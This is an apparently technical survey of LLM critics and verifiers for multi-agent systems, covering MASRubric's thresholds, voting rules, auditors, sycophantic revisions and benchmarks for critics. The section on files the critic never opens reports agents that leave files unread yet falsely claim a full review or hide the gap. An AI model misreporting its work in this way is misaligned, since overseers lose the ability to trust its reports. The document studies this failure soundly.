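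Part of the advantage of checking another model family's work may be that the errors are easier to catch. A strong model checking its own work has only a strong solver's mistakes to find, whereas many solvers in other families are weaker, so they make more mistakes and leave more room for improvement.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this explanation. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's mathematics, and all three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. But there were also signs of leniency towards a model's own work. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. It also raised fewer false alarms on them than on GPT-5's, accepting 93 per cent of its own correct solutions but only 85 per cent of GPT-5's.

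Using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, so pairing leading models from different developers may provide less independence than expected.

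Song's own experiment found some benefit from combining models. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in new conversations found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7 per cent. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

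In Xiang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.7's programs did worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them than when Claude reviewed them itself, which also suggests that the critic's ability matters more than its origin.

In the harness study, the critics came from the same family as two of the seven coding models, both Qwen. On Terminal-Bench, the critics raised the Qwen models' scores by an average of 12.6 points, compared with 5.7 for the other five. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen models gained 2.6 points and the others 6.5. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of family by itself, but together they give no sign that a critic from the same family is consistently worse. These critics could also run the work, whereas Lu and colleagues' verifiers had to judge from the problem and the answer. Running a test can expose an error that both models would miss when reading.

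When choosing a single critic, the model's skill at checking matters more than whether it comes from a different developer. A different model is more useful as a second critic, if it is also good at checking.

### Files that the critic never opens

A critic that opens files for itself may leave some unread, then approve the work as though it had checked everything. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, testing 12 models in five scenarios, including a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. Each collection of files was small enough to fit in the model's context. A program examined the record of each run and counted a file as opened if the model had received even one line found only in that file.

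By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely to admit that a review was incomplete.

Agents reported 83.2 per cent of planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8 per cent when they had not. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects. Agents that opened every file still missed 32.4 per cent, partly because they didn't always read the whole file.

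These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The problem doesn't arise in this form for MASRubric's critic, which receives the whole message in its prompt.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to delegate parts of the review increased the share of runs in which agents opened every file, but it didn't make the final report reliable. When a review was still incomplete, the main agent didn't disclose this in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

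A safer method is for the harness to record which files reach the critic and compare them with the files it was supposed to read. If any are missing, the harness should treat a pass as an unfinished review. An objection can still be valid, because a fatal error in one file doesn't depend on what the others contain.

The harness can also cause an incomplete review by cutting off the critic's input. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes software that sends the work of one company's coding agent to another company's model for review. In a trial with 20 pieces of work, the reviewer reported a material problem in eight. But the software had been accepting reviews of shortened input as complete, and tests at four levels of truncation reproduced the fault. A later test showed that the software also accepted a well-formed verdict when the reviewing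 program had ended with an error. A harness therefore has to confirm that the full input arrived and that the review finished normally before it accepts a pass.

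## From flaw verdicts to revision or rejection

A critic that checks a message for several named risks gives several verdicts, and the system has to turn them into one decision. In MASRubric, Wang and colleagues combine the verdicts into a satisfaction rate:

$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{criteria violated}}{\text{criteria checked}}$$

The system compares *p* with a threshold, which is 60 per cent for mathematics and 100 per cent for code. There are three possible outcomes:

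- **Pass.** If *p* reaches the threshold, the system sends the message on to the other agents.
- **Revise.** If *p* falls short, the peer agent receives the critic's reasons for each flaw verdict and produces its output again. The critic then selects criteria afresh and audits the new version. This can happen up to three times.
- **Withhold.** If the third revision also falls short, the other agents never see the message.

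A message can therefore go through four audits. The peer agent sees the critic's objections but not which checks its work passed. If a message passes despite some flaw verdicts, the system discards those objections, so the next agent doesn't see them.

Of the 18,270 messages in Wang and colleagues' main mathematics run, about 83 per cent passed the first audit, 15.4 per cent passed after at least one revision, and the system withheld 1.4 per cent. On the four hardest benchmarks, it accepted 31 to 41 per cent after revision and withheld 4 to 8 per cent. A revised message passes when the critic raises too few objections to block it, so it may still be wrong.

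Withholding messages can leave a system with too few to work with. *AgentDropoutV2*, the earlier version of the system, restarted a task if too few messages survived. The newer pseudocode has no such step and returns the last agent's message as the answer. Read literally, it would return nothing if the critic had withheld that message.

### How many flaw verdicts a message can survive

With five criteria and a 60 per cent threshold, a message passes even if the critic finds a fatal error under two of them. The number of objections needed for a revision depends on how many criteria the critic selected. The table shows this for mathematics, along with the share of audits that used each number of criteria. The last column is an illustrative calculation that assumes each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

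| Criteria checked | Share of audits (%) | Flaw verdicts needed for a revision | Chance of sending back sound work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 1 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 3 | 0.1 |

One objection was enough to send work back in about a quarter of audits, while most of the others required two. This difference comes from the number of criteria the critic chose, not from the work itself. A message with one serious objection goes back if the critic chose two criteria but passes if it chose three.

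For code, any objection triggers a revision. With three criteria and the same 5 per cent rate, the system would send back sound code with probability

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

The 60 per cent rule protects sound work much better than the 100 per cent rule, but it catches fewer of the errors that only one criterion covers. Suppose the critic checks three criteria and recognises an error 80 per cent of the time when a criterion covers it. If only one criterion covers the error, the message goes back about 8 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent rule, because the second objection it needs has to come from a false alarm. Under the 100 per cent rule, it goes back 82 per cent of the time. If all three criteria cover the error, the figures are 90 and 99 per cent.

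The lower threshold therefore works well only when several criteria catch the same mistake, as they did in the nonagon problem, where most of the selected criteria concerned angles or perimeters. But Wang and colleagues also remove near-duplicates from the bank so that an audit covers a wider range of errors, which makes it less likely that two criteria will catch the same one.

These calculations probably understate the rate of false alarms. The same model reads the same message for every check, so if it misunderstands the message, it may wrongly report a flaw under every criterion. In the extreme case where all five checks always err together, a 60 per cent threshold would send back 5 per cent of sound work instead of 0.1 per cent.

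### When the critic selects no criterion

If the critic decides that none of the retrieved criteria apply, the satisfaction rate becomes 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. Wang and colleagues don't give a rule for this case. It occurred in 0.6 per cent of audits with Qwen3-8B but was much more common with Qwen3-14B, reaching 19.6 per cent on AMC23, a set of 40 American competition problems.

When an audit is empty, the critic has found nothing wrong only because it has checked nothing. Treating the audit as a pass would make it look the same as one in which the work passed five checks, and treating it as a failure would send the peer agent back to revise with no feedback. A better fallback would be MASRubric's generic criterion, which would add one check, and only for messages whose audit is empty.

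### What the whole system gained

Wang and colleagues tested MASRubric on two arrangements of agents. With a fixed order of agents, it raised average accuracy on the nine mathematics benchmarks by 1.59 points, from 51.15 to 52.74 per cent. When the system chose the next agent during the run, accuracy rose by 2.83 points, from 50.86 to 53.69 per cent. The gains were larger on the hard benchmarks, at 2.45 and 3.59 points respectively. On the easy ones, using a scoring model to pick the best of three candidates worked better than MASRubric.

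On four code benchmarks, the average solve rate rose from 46.63 to 48.37 per cent. The published percentages imply that the number of solved problems rose from 433 to 454 out of 983. Of the 21 additional solutions, 12 were on LiveCodeBench, seven on MBPP, and one each on HumanEval and CodeContests.

With MASRubric's audits, the system used 2.63 times as many tokens in mathematics as it did without them, and the critic accounted for about half of the total. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because when the agents reviewed and revised their own output instead, they used 2.76 times as many tokens and lost 1.97 points. A vote over final answers gained 0.45 points, but it used slightly fewer tokens than the plain system, so this comparison doesn't show what a vote could achieve with as many tokens as MASRubric used.

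All the agents and critics in these tests were small Qwen3 models, with 8 or 14 billion parameters and thinking mode turned off. A model that reasons before it replies can correct some of its own mistakes, which would leave fewer for a critic to catch. It might also be a better critic, so the results don't show whether the gain would grow or shrink with stronger models.

The ablations varied the number of revisions and the threshold. The total number of correct answers in the last column comes from the published percentages.

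| Setting | Average accuracy (%) | Correct answers out of 3,048 |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50.86 | 2,223 |
| Up to three revisions, 60% threshold (default) | 53.69 | 2,268 |
| Up to one revision | 52.08 | 2,235 |
| Up to two revisions | 52.28 | 2,253 |
| Up to four revisions | 51.75 | 2,214 |
| 40% threshold | 51.27 | 2,237 |
| 100% threshold | 52.31 | 2,247 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that one or two revisions leave some flaws only partly repaired, while a fourth may lead the agent to overcorrect. The overcorrection explanation is doubtful. Only messages that have failed four audits can receive a fourth revision, and these were 1.4 per cent of all messages in the main run. Yet with a fourth revision allowed, the system gave 54 fewer correct answers than with three, and nine fewer than with no audit. Changes to so few messages could hardly explain the whole drop, so much of it is probably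 chance variation between runs. If chance can move the total this far, the 15-answer lead of three revisions (the default) over two is weak evidence for allowing a third.

The threshold results have a similar weakness. With three criteria, thresholds of 40 and 60 per cent have the same effect, because one objection leaves *p* at 67 per cent and two leave it at 33. They also have the same effect with a single criterion. Lowering the threshold therefore changed the rule for fewer than two in five audits, yet it removed most of the gain in average accuracy. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that a low threshold lets more flawed messages through, is plausible but can account for only part of a difference this large. The published ablations also cover only mathematics, so they provide no evidence that 100 per cent is the right threshold for code.

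### The nonagon problem, audit by audit

In the nonagon problem, the solver had to check two answers that other agents had proposed for the perimeter. One agent had treated each rounded corner as a quarter circle and got 18 + 9π/2. The other had used the interior angle and got 18 + 7π. Both answers were wrong, but the solver rejected only the first and accepted the second. Wang and colleagues still present the problem as an example of the audit working, since the final answer was right.

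The five flaw verdicts in the first audit set *p* to 0. One cited the claim that the perimeter was 18 + 9π/2, which the solver had quoted only to reject. The critic suggested replacing the quarter circles with arcs "tied to the nonagon's angle", which the solver had already done.

This feedback pointed the solver back towards its own mistake. In the revision, the solver explained that the quarter-circle assumption was invalid because the interior angle was 7π/9. It had never made that assumption, but it accepted the criticism and left its actual error uncorrected.

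In the second audit, the critic found a flaw on three of the five criteria, so *p* was 40 per cent and the solver had to revise again. If the critic had passed one more criterion, *p* would have been exactly 60 per cent, and 18 + 7π would have gone to the other agents even though the critic had named the right angle in two verdicts. The corrected answer, 18 + 2π, passed all five checks in the third audit.

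The critic gave 15 verdicts on this message. With a limit of one revision, the system would have withheld it after the second audit. The example shows that further revisions can help, but also that a bad first round can waste a revision and strengthen a wrong argument.

### Votes and vetoes

The usual alternatives to a satisfaction rate are voting rules, in which a model judges the same work several times. Nie and colleagues describe three. A system can reject the work if the share of negative judgements reaches a chosen level, such as a majority. "Pessimistic" voting rejects it if any judgement is negative, and optimistic voting rejects it only if all of them are.

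Suppose a critic objects to sound work 20 per cent of the time and to faulty work 60 per cent of the time, and that repeated readings are independent. Five readings would give these results:

| Rule | Sound work rejected (%) | Faulty work rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 20 | 60 |
| Any of five objects | 67 | 99 |
| At least three of five object | 6 | 68 |
| All five object | 0.03 | 8 |

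A majority improves both figures because random mistakes partly cancel out. It therefore makes sense when every reading answers the same question, but not when each check covers a different risk. A program that skips the last item in a list is still broken even if it handles empty lists and negative numbers correctly, so two passes shouldn't outvote that failure. It would make more sense to repeat each check a few times, take a majority for each risk, and reject the work if any risk is confirmed, though this takes several times as many calls.

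Voting helps when a judge's verdicts are inconsistent. When gpt-oss-120b judged each solution only once, it rejected more than 10 per cent of the valid solutions in Putnam100, the set of university competition problems. With voting and a suitable cut-off, Nie and colleagues kept that rate within 10 per cent and still rejected 45.5 per cent of the invalid solutions. OSVerify raised the share of invalid solutions rejected to 77.9 per cent.

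*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an extreme case in which every reviewer made the same mistake, so no vote could have corrected it. In a search for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, all ten agents assigned to review one finding confirmed it. They believed that an attacker could send altered encrypted messages and learn from the program's responses whether each one had decrypted into the right format, which would gradually reveal the secret. Another agent compiled the program and ran three test cases, which all produced the same response, so the attacker would learn nothing. The reviewers had all assumed that a correct format meant the program had recovered the real key, which isn't true of altered messages.

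Unanimous rejection can be just as misleading. Agents in the same project all dismissed a bug in lcms2, a colour management library, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent assigned instead to look for other ways to trigger the bug found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. The bug later received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

### A second reviewer for the findings

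MASRubric sends the critic's objections directly to the peer agent. A system can instead have a second reviewer check the objections first, which is useful if the critic raises many false alarms. The main design choice is what the second reviewer must show to overturn a verdict.

In *AEGIS*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for security vulnerabilities in code. One agent flags suspicious lines, and another traces where the data in them comes from and goes. A verifier then argues both for and against a vulnerability and gives a verdict. An auditor reviews the argument and can overturn the verdict only by naming at least one specific flaw that undermines the conclusion, such as a safety check that isn't on the relevant path or a guess about unseen code.

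Fang and colleagues tested this on 435 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role. The auditor overturned 186 of 870 verdicts, nearly all of them from "vulnerable" to "safe". It was right in 105 cases and wrong in 81. The false alarm rate fell from 60.9 to 36.8 per cent, but so did the share of vulnerable functions caught, from 69.0 to 50.3 per cent. Overall accuracy rose only from about 54 to 57 per cent.

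Requiring a specific flaw evidently didn't make the auditor reliable, since more than two in five of its objections led to a wrong reversal. It also cited more than three flaws per overturned verdict, many of types not on its list. As with a critic's proposed fix, a model can usually produce a specific reason, whether or not it's a good one.

On this balanced set, the auditor does more good than harm unless missing a vulnerability is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one function in ten were vulnerable and the rates stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 12 times.

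Many of the wrong reversals involved missing protection, such as a length that the program never checks. The verifier had correctly inferred a vulnerability from the missing check, but the auditor tended to dismiss the inference as speculation because the trace records only code that exists. A second reviewer can therefore remove the reports of omissions that a critic's prompt has to specifically allow.

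The quality of the verifier's argument also mattered. When Fang and colleagues removed the requirement to argue both sides but kept the auditor, the system caught only 19.3 per cent of vulnerable functions. The auditor found faults in most of the looser arguments, including those that reached the right verdict.

*Refute-or-Promote* makes findings easier to reject. In the first stage, one agent argues that a suspected bug is real while two others try to disprove it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A single refutation grounded in the code is enough to reject the finding. The remaining findings go through a second, larger round, then a practical test where possible, and finally review by a critic from another model family.

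Over 31 days, this process rejected about 79 per cent of roughly 171 suspected bugs. Four of the remaining bugs received entries in the public catalogue. A strict filter makes sense because maintainers of open-source software already receive more false reports than they can handle. But Agarwal did not measure how many real bugs the process rejected. The lcms2 bug was one, and a person had to decide to reopen that case. Agarwal also did not test the stages separately, and the rules changed during the project.

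In a revision round, how strict to be about which objections to pass on depends on what happens to a false alarm. If a person has to investigate every objection, one good refutation may be enough to drop it. If the peer agent can test objections with little effort, it's better to pass on doubtful ones too, but this is safe only if the agent can tell wrong objections from right ones.

### When a revision spoils sound work

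A peer agent often can't tell when a complaint about its work is mistaken. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, gave five Gemini models mistaken complaints about correct work. In one test, a model judged whether code met each of its requirements, then read a complaint that named no failing case. The models changed their verdict on 12.2 per cent of the requirements that the code did meet. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong.

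In another test, five models received mistaken criticism of their finished reports and calculations, all of which met the grading standard. They spoiled 41 of the 75 in response, ranging from all 15 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to none for Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five. This suggests that newer models may resist bad criticism much better, although 15 cases per model is a small sample.

The critics in these tests were simulated users with brief, unsupported objections. A critic that follows MASRubric's template has to give a quote, a reason and a fix. Those details make a wrong objection easier to check but may also make it more convincing. Bui's results don't show which effect is stronger.

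Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the net effect of acting on a critic's warnings. Let *f* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a critic, *r* the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$f \times r - (1 - f) \times d$$

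The critic helps only if *f* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). When an agent already succeeds most of the time, the critic has few failures to fix and could turn many successes into failures.

The code review experiment by Xiang and colleagues fits this pattern. Given the rates at which GPT-5.5 fixed Claude Opus 4.7's failing programs and broke working ones, its reviews could have helped only a writer that failed more than 29 per cent of problems, and Claude had failed only 8.6 per cent. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the threshold was about 7 per cent, and GPT-5.5 had failed 28 per cent.

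Vasudev and colleagues found that even an accurate critic can make an agent fail much more often. They trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several facts, these interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 to at most 38.5 per cent. Qwen3-8B, the model that MASRubric uses, lost between 2 and 7 points. On simulated household tasks, where Qwen3-8B succeeded only 5.8 per cent of the time, the warning raised its success rate by 2.8 points.

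The warnings said only that failure was likely, so they were even vaguer than the critic's first audit of the nonagon problem. Some of the apparent damage is also due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once may fail it on a second attempt even without criticism. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 tasks, with and without the critic, to estimate *r* and *d* before using the critic. A trial of that size can detect a loss of 25 points but can't reliably detect one of 2 or 3.

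Telling the peer agent to stand firm works poorly. In Bui's coding tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash given such instructions left its code unchanged after 54 to 70 per cent of valid bug reports. A better method was to have the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it read the criticism. With this record and a rule for using it, the five models spoiled 9 of the 75 sound reports instead of 41, and repaired 23 of the 25 faulty ones instead of 24. When they wrote the record after reading the criticism, they spoiled 34 sound reports.

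Bui's rule also requires a confident agent to keep its work when an objection is vague and ask which case failed. If the objection is specific, the agent tests that point and revises only if the test reveals an error. MASRubric has no step in which the peer agent can question the critic, so the solver in the nonagon problem had to rewrite its answer without knowing which angle was wrong.

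## Measuring whether a critic is right

A multi-agent system's accuracy is a poor guide to its critic's accuracy. Wang and colleagues report how many problems MASRubric's agents solved with and without audits, and what share of messages the critic passed, sent back or withheld. They don't report how often the critic raised false alarms or missed errors.

Different kinds of critic could have produced the 2.83-point gain in mathematics. One might find most errors but give advice that the solver can't use. Another might object almost at random, with the gain coming from the extra attempts, which is how false rejections helped coding agents in the harness study. MASRubric's critic sent back more messages on harder benchmarks, but this could mean either that it found more errors or that it rejected more correct messages.

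A developer could estimate both of a critic's error rates by having an expert check some of the messages it rejected and some it passed. In Wang and colleagues' main mathematics run, the critic rejected about 17 per cent of messages at the first audit. Suppose the expert read 100 rejected messages and 100 passed ones, and found fatal errors in 60 of the rejected messages and 5 of the passed ones. For every 1,000 messages, the critic would have rejected 102 faulty and 68 sound ones, and passed about 42 faulty and 788 sound ones. It would have caught 71 per cent of the faulty messages and wrongly rejected 8 per cent of the sound ones.

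Reading only the messages the critic rejected would reveal its false alarms but none of the errors it missed. Even when accepted messages are read too, the estimate of how many errors the critic catches is rough. If 5 errors turn up in 100 accepted messages, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, so the critic might have caught as few as 52 per cent of the errors or as many as 88 per cent.

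### Pairs of sound and faulty work

A more controlled test gives the critic a sound and a faulty version of the same work, one at a time. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) has 114 such pairs, built from modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Both modules in a pair have the same specification, and a simulation confirmed that one works and the other fails. The critic receives the specification and one module, and is not told that the other exists.

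Testing a critic on pairs of modules, one faulty and one sound, shows whether it simply rejects most of what it reads. GPT-4.1 caught 98 per cent of the faulty modules but judged both modules correctly in only 40 per cent of pairs, because it also rejected most of the sound ones.

The same pairs can test a change to the prompt. Mahmud reversed the order of the fields for three models that normally gave short answers, so that the reason came before the verdict, and accuracy rose by 8 points on average. This is a more direct test than studies of general-purpose judges provide. Telling the models to trace the circuit step by step did not help when the tracing came after the verdict. Making both changes together raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

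A test of a critic that looks for fatal errors should also include work with a harmless flaw. For the function that finds the largest sum of *k* consecutive numbers, a full test would include a fast correct program, a slow correct one and one that stops one position too early. Without the slow program, a critic that rejected work for any flaw could get a perfect score.

Errors planted in a long document need to be spread across several copies, because a paper with a dozen errors doesn't resemble ordinary work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one clean copy of each scientific paper and three altered copies, each with four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the citations and one of a general kind. Across the altered copies, each type of error is subtle once, clear once and blatant once, so the results can show whether a critic finds only the obvious errors.

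### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors is easy, and the tester knows exactly where each one is. In *AEGIS: Automated Error Generation and Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted errors in whole runs of agents. (Their system is unrelated to the vulnerability checker of the same name by Fang and colleagues.) They started with runs that ended in a correct answer, then had a model alter one or more agents' instructions or messages. They kept an altered run only if it failed, which left 9,533 failures labelled with the responsible agents and the types of error. This filter suits a test of whether a critic misses fatal errors, but it discards the harmless errors needed to test whether a critic raises false alarms.

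Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. Forty-two of Mahmud's designs had two faulty versions. A language model wrote one while trying to produce a correct module, and the other contained a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. Across 12 models, critics missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 cases and the planted one in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator looks out of place, whereas a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same pattern in scientific papers, where every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

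In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), code reviewers had an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic samples but only 0.066 on real code changes.

Low scores on natural errors can also reflect an incomplete answer key. *PROBE* (2026) had ten models search entire software projects for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs the maintainers later fixed. The best model found 20.8 per cent of those bugs, and most findings matched none of them. But a panel of model judges considered most of the findings real bugs. The models mainly found local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs. An unmatched finding may be a false alarm or a bug nobody has fixed yet, so someone has to check a sample.

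The best test material for a critic is work from the peer agent it will check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers used in training, recommends this because a verifier's errors change as the model it checks improves. A critic that catches a weak solver's arithmetic slips may still miss a strong solver's subtler mistakes.

### Mistakes in the test set

Some apparent errors by the critic are mistakes in the test. Mahmud found six pairs in which the "faulty" module was logically correct and had failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. These six accounted for half of the missed errors in the original set of 120, so Mahmud removed them from the main results.

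Items assumed to be sound can have hidden faults. For one study, Dong prepared 74 scientific reports that were supposed to be clean, and the auditor flagged 12 of them, an apparent false alarm rate of 16 per cent. Reading every objection showed that eight were right, for example because a unit label contradicted the program's documentation, and only four were mistaken.

Even carefully written benchmarks contain errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in which an AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then examined the problems and found errors in 42 per cent of them.

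A critic can also score well on a test set without understanding the work. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs graded by people. They wrote a rule that rejected a proof if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise accepted it only if it contained a row of three hyphens. The rule was right 65 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that were most often correct also tended to separate sections with hyphens. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model to each problem removes both clues.

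A test of a critic has to record technical failures separately from verdicts. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof-checking system with three verifiers, one of which returned an error message instead of a review. The system stored this as a rejection, so the record showed all three rejecting the proof. If the proof was faulty, a test based on that record would wrongly credit the failed verifier with detecting the fault.

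### Scoring the location and the reason

Jin and Chen found that a critic can correctly reject work but misdiagnose the error. A test that scores only the verdict counts this as a success.

Benchmarks of step-by-step reasoning deal with this by asking where the error is. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains the scoring of ProcessBench, a widely used set of mathematical solutions. For a faulty solution, the model has to identify the first wrong step. For a correct one, it has to report that there is no error. The final score is

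$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where *a* is the accuracy on faulty solutions and *b* the accuracy on correct ones. A model that accepts everything has *a* = 0 and therefore scores zero, even if most of the solutions are correct.

The full version of the MR-Ben benchmark, as described in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), requires a critic to explain and correct an error as well as find it. Agent Error Bench, which *GPRM* (2026) uses, contains records of agents at work and requires the critic to identify the earliest critical step and the part of the agent responsible.

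The first wrong step is not always fatal, so Kong and colleagues recorded the first fatal error separately from the recoverable ones in VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, scores each critic's explanation against the experts' notes. Its scores agreed with human assessments 96.7 per cent of the time.

Mahmud used two models to judge the critics' explanations, a third to settle disagreements, and a human check of every explanation judged false. Of 1,309 correct rejections, 94 per cent identified the real defect. Weak critics did much worse. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 per cent of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41 per cent. Both judges were also biased, giving higher marks to explanations from models made by their own developer.

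### When fatal errors are rare

Many tests contain about as much faulty work as sound work, but fatal errors may be much rarer in a working system. Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 50 contain a fatal error. A critic that catches 80 per cent of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones will flag 40 faulty outputs and 95 sound ones, so only about 30 per cent of its flags are correct.

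On a test with 500 faulty and 500 sound outputs, the same critic would make 400 correct accusations and 50 false ones, so 89 per cent would be right. The critic hasn't changed, only the share of faulty work. If *q* is that share, *s* the share of errors caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the proportion of accusations that are right is

$$\frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)f}$$

In the example with 50 errors, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 to about 4 per cent for half of the accusations to be right.

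Overall accuracy is misleading. The critic judges 895 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, but one that passed everything would judge 950 correctly and catch no faults. The critic's passes are still informative, because only 10 of the 865 outputs it passes are faulty. That is 1.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all outputs.

In research, the rare items are often the valid ones, because a model may generate many attempts at an open problem and solve it only occasionally. Nie and colleagues measure a critic in this setting by the number of candidates an expert has to read for each valid one that survives. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, TNR the share of invalid work that the critic rejects, and FNR the share of valid work that it rejects, which is its false alarm rate. Out of *N* candidates, the critic passes *Np*(1 − FNR) valid ones and *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) invalid ones.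 Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives

$$\text{candidates read per valid one kept} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p(1-\text{FNR})}$$

If 5 per cent of candidates are valid, an expert without a critic reads an average of 20 candidates for each valid one. The table applies the formula to the OSVerify results on Putnam100, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Method | Invalid work rejected (%) | Candidates read per valid one kept |
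|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0 | 20.0 |
| Voting | 38.4 | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 3.1 |

The calculation assumes that the rates measured on the benchmark, where nearly half of the solutions were valid, also hold elsewhere. It also leaves out the harm of losing a valid solution, which is why Nie and colleagues set a limit on false alarms first. Accuracy would again be misleading, because a critic that rejected every candidate would be 95 per cent accurate while discarding every valid solution.

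### How recent models score

Advanced proofs remain difficult for critics. VerifierBench contains 888 model-written proofs at university and doctoral level. The table shows percentage results, published in July 2026, for some of the models. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the critic's explanation also agreed with the experts'.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected for the right reason |
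|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

No model did well on both valid and faulty proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof but accepted most of the faulty ones. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many errors, but nearly all of its false alarms came from treating something inconsequential, such as skipping a step that mathematicians usually omit, as a serious fault. The figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary proof checking, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's verdicts had varied. Newer versions of several of these models have since appeared.

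Skill at writing proofs only partly predicts skill at checking them. On 31 problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, better proof writers tended to reject more faulty proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but their overall scores as critics were only slightly better (0.21) because some also rejected many valid proofs. Training a model specifically as a critic helped more. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if the model accepted it in all eight readings. On 94 new proofs, its balanced score for the verdict alone was 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

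Awarding partial marks is harder still, even for people. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to olympiad problems so that each solution would lose a chosen number of points. Two experts gave the same mark out of seven to only 58 per cent of the 48 solutions, though they were within one point on 85 per cent. None of the 20 models tested matched the experts' level of agreement.

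The best critics are now very accurate on short pieces of code. The table shows some of Mahmud's results from November 2026, as percentages. The models could not run the code.

| Model | Missed errors | False alarms | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 86.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8 | 14.9 | 84.2 |
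| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

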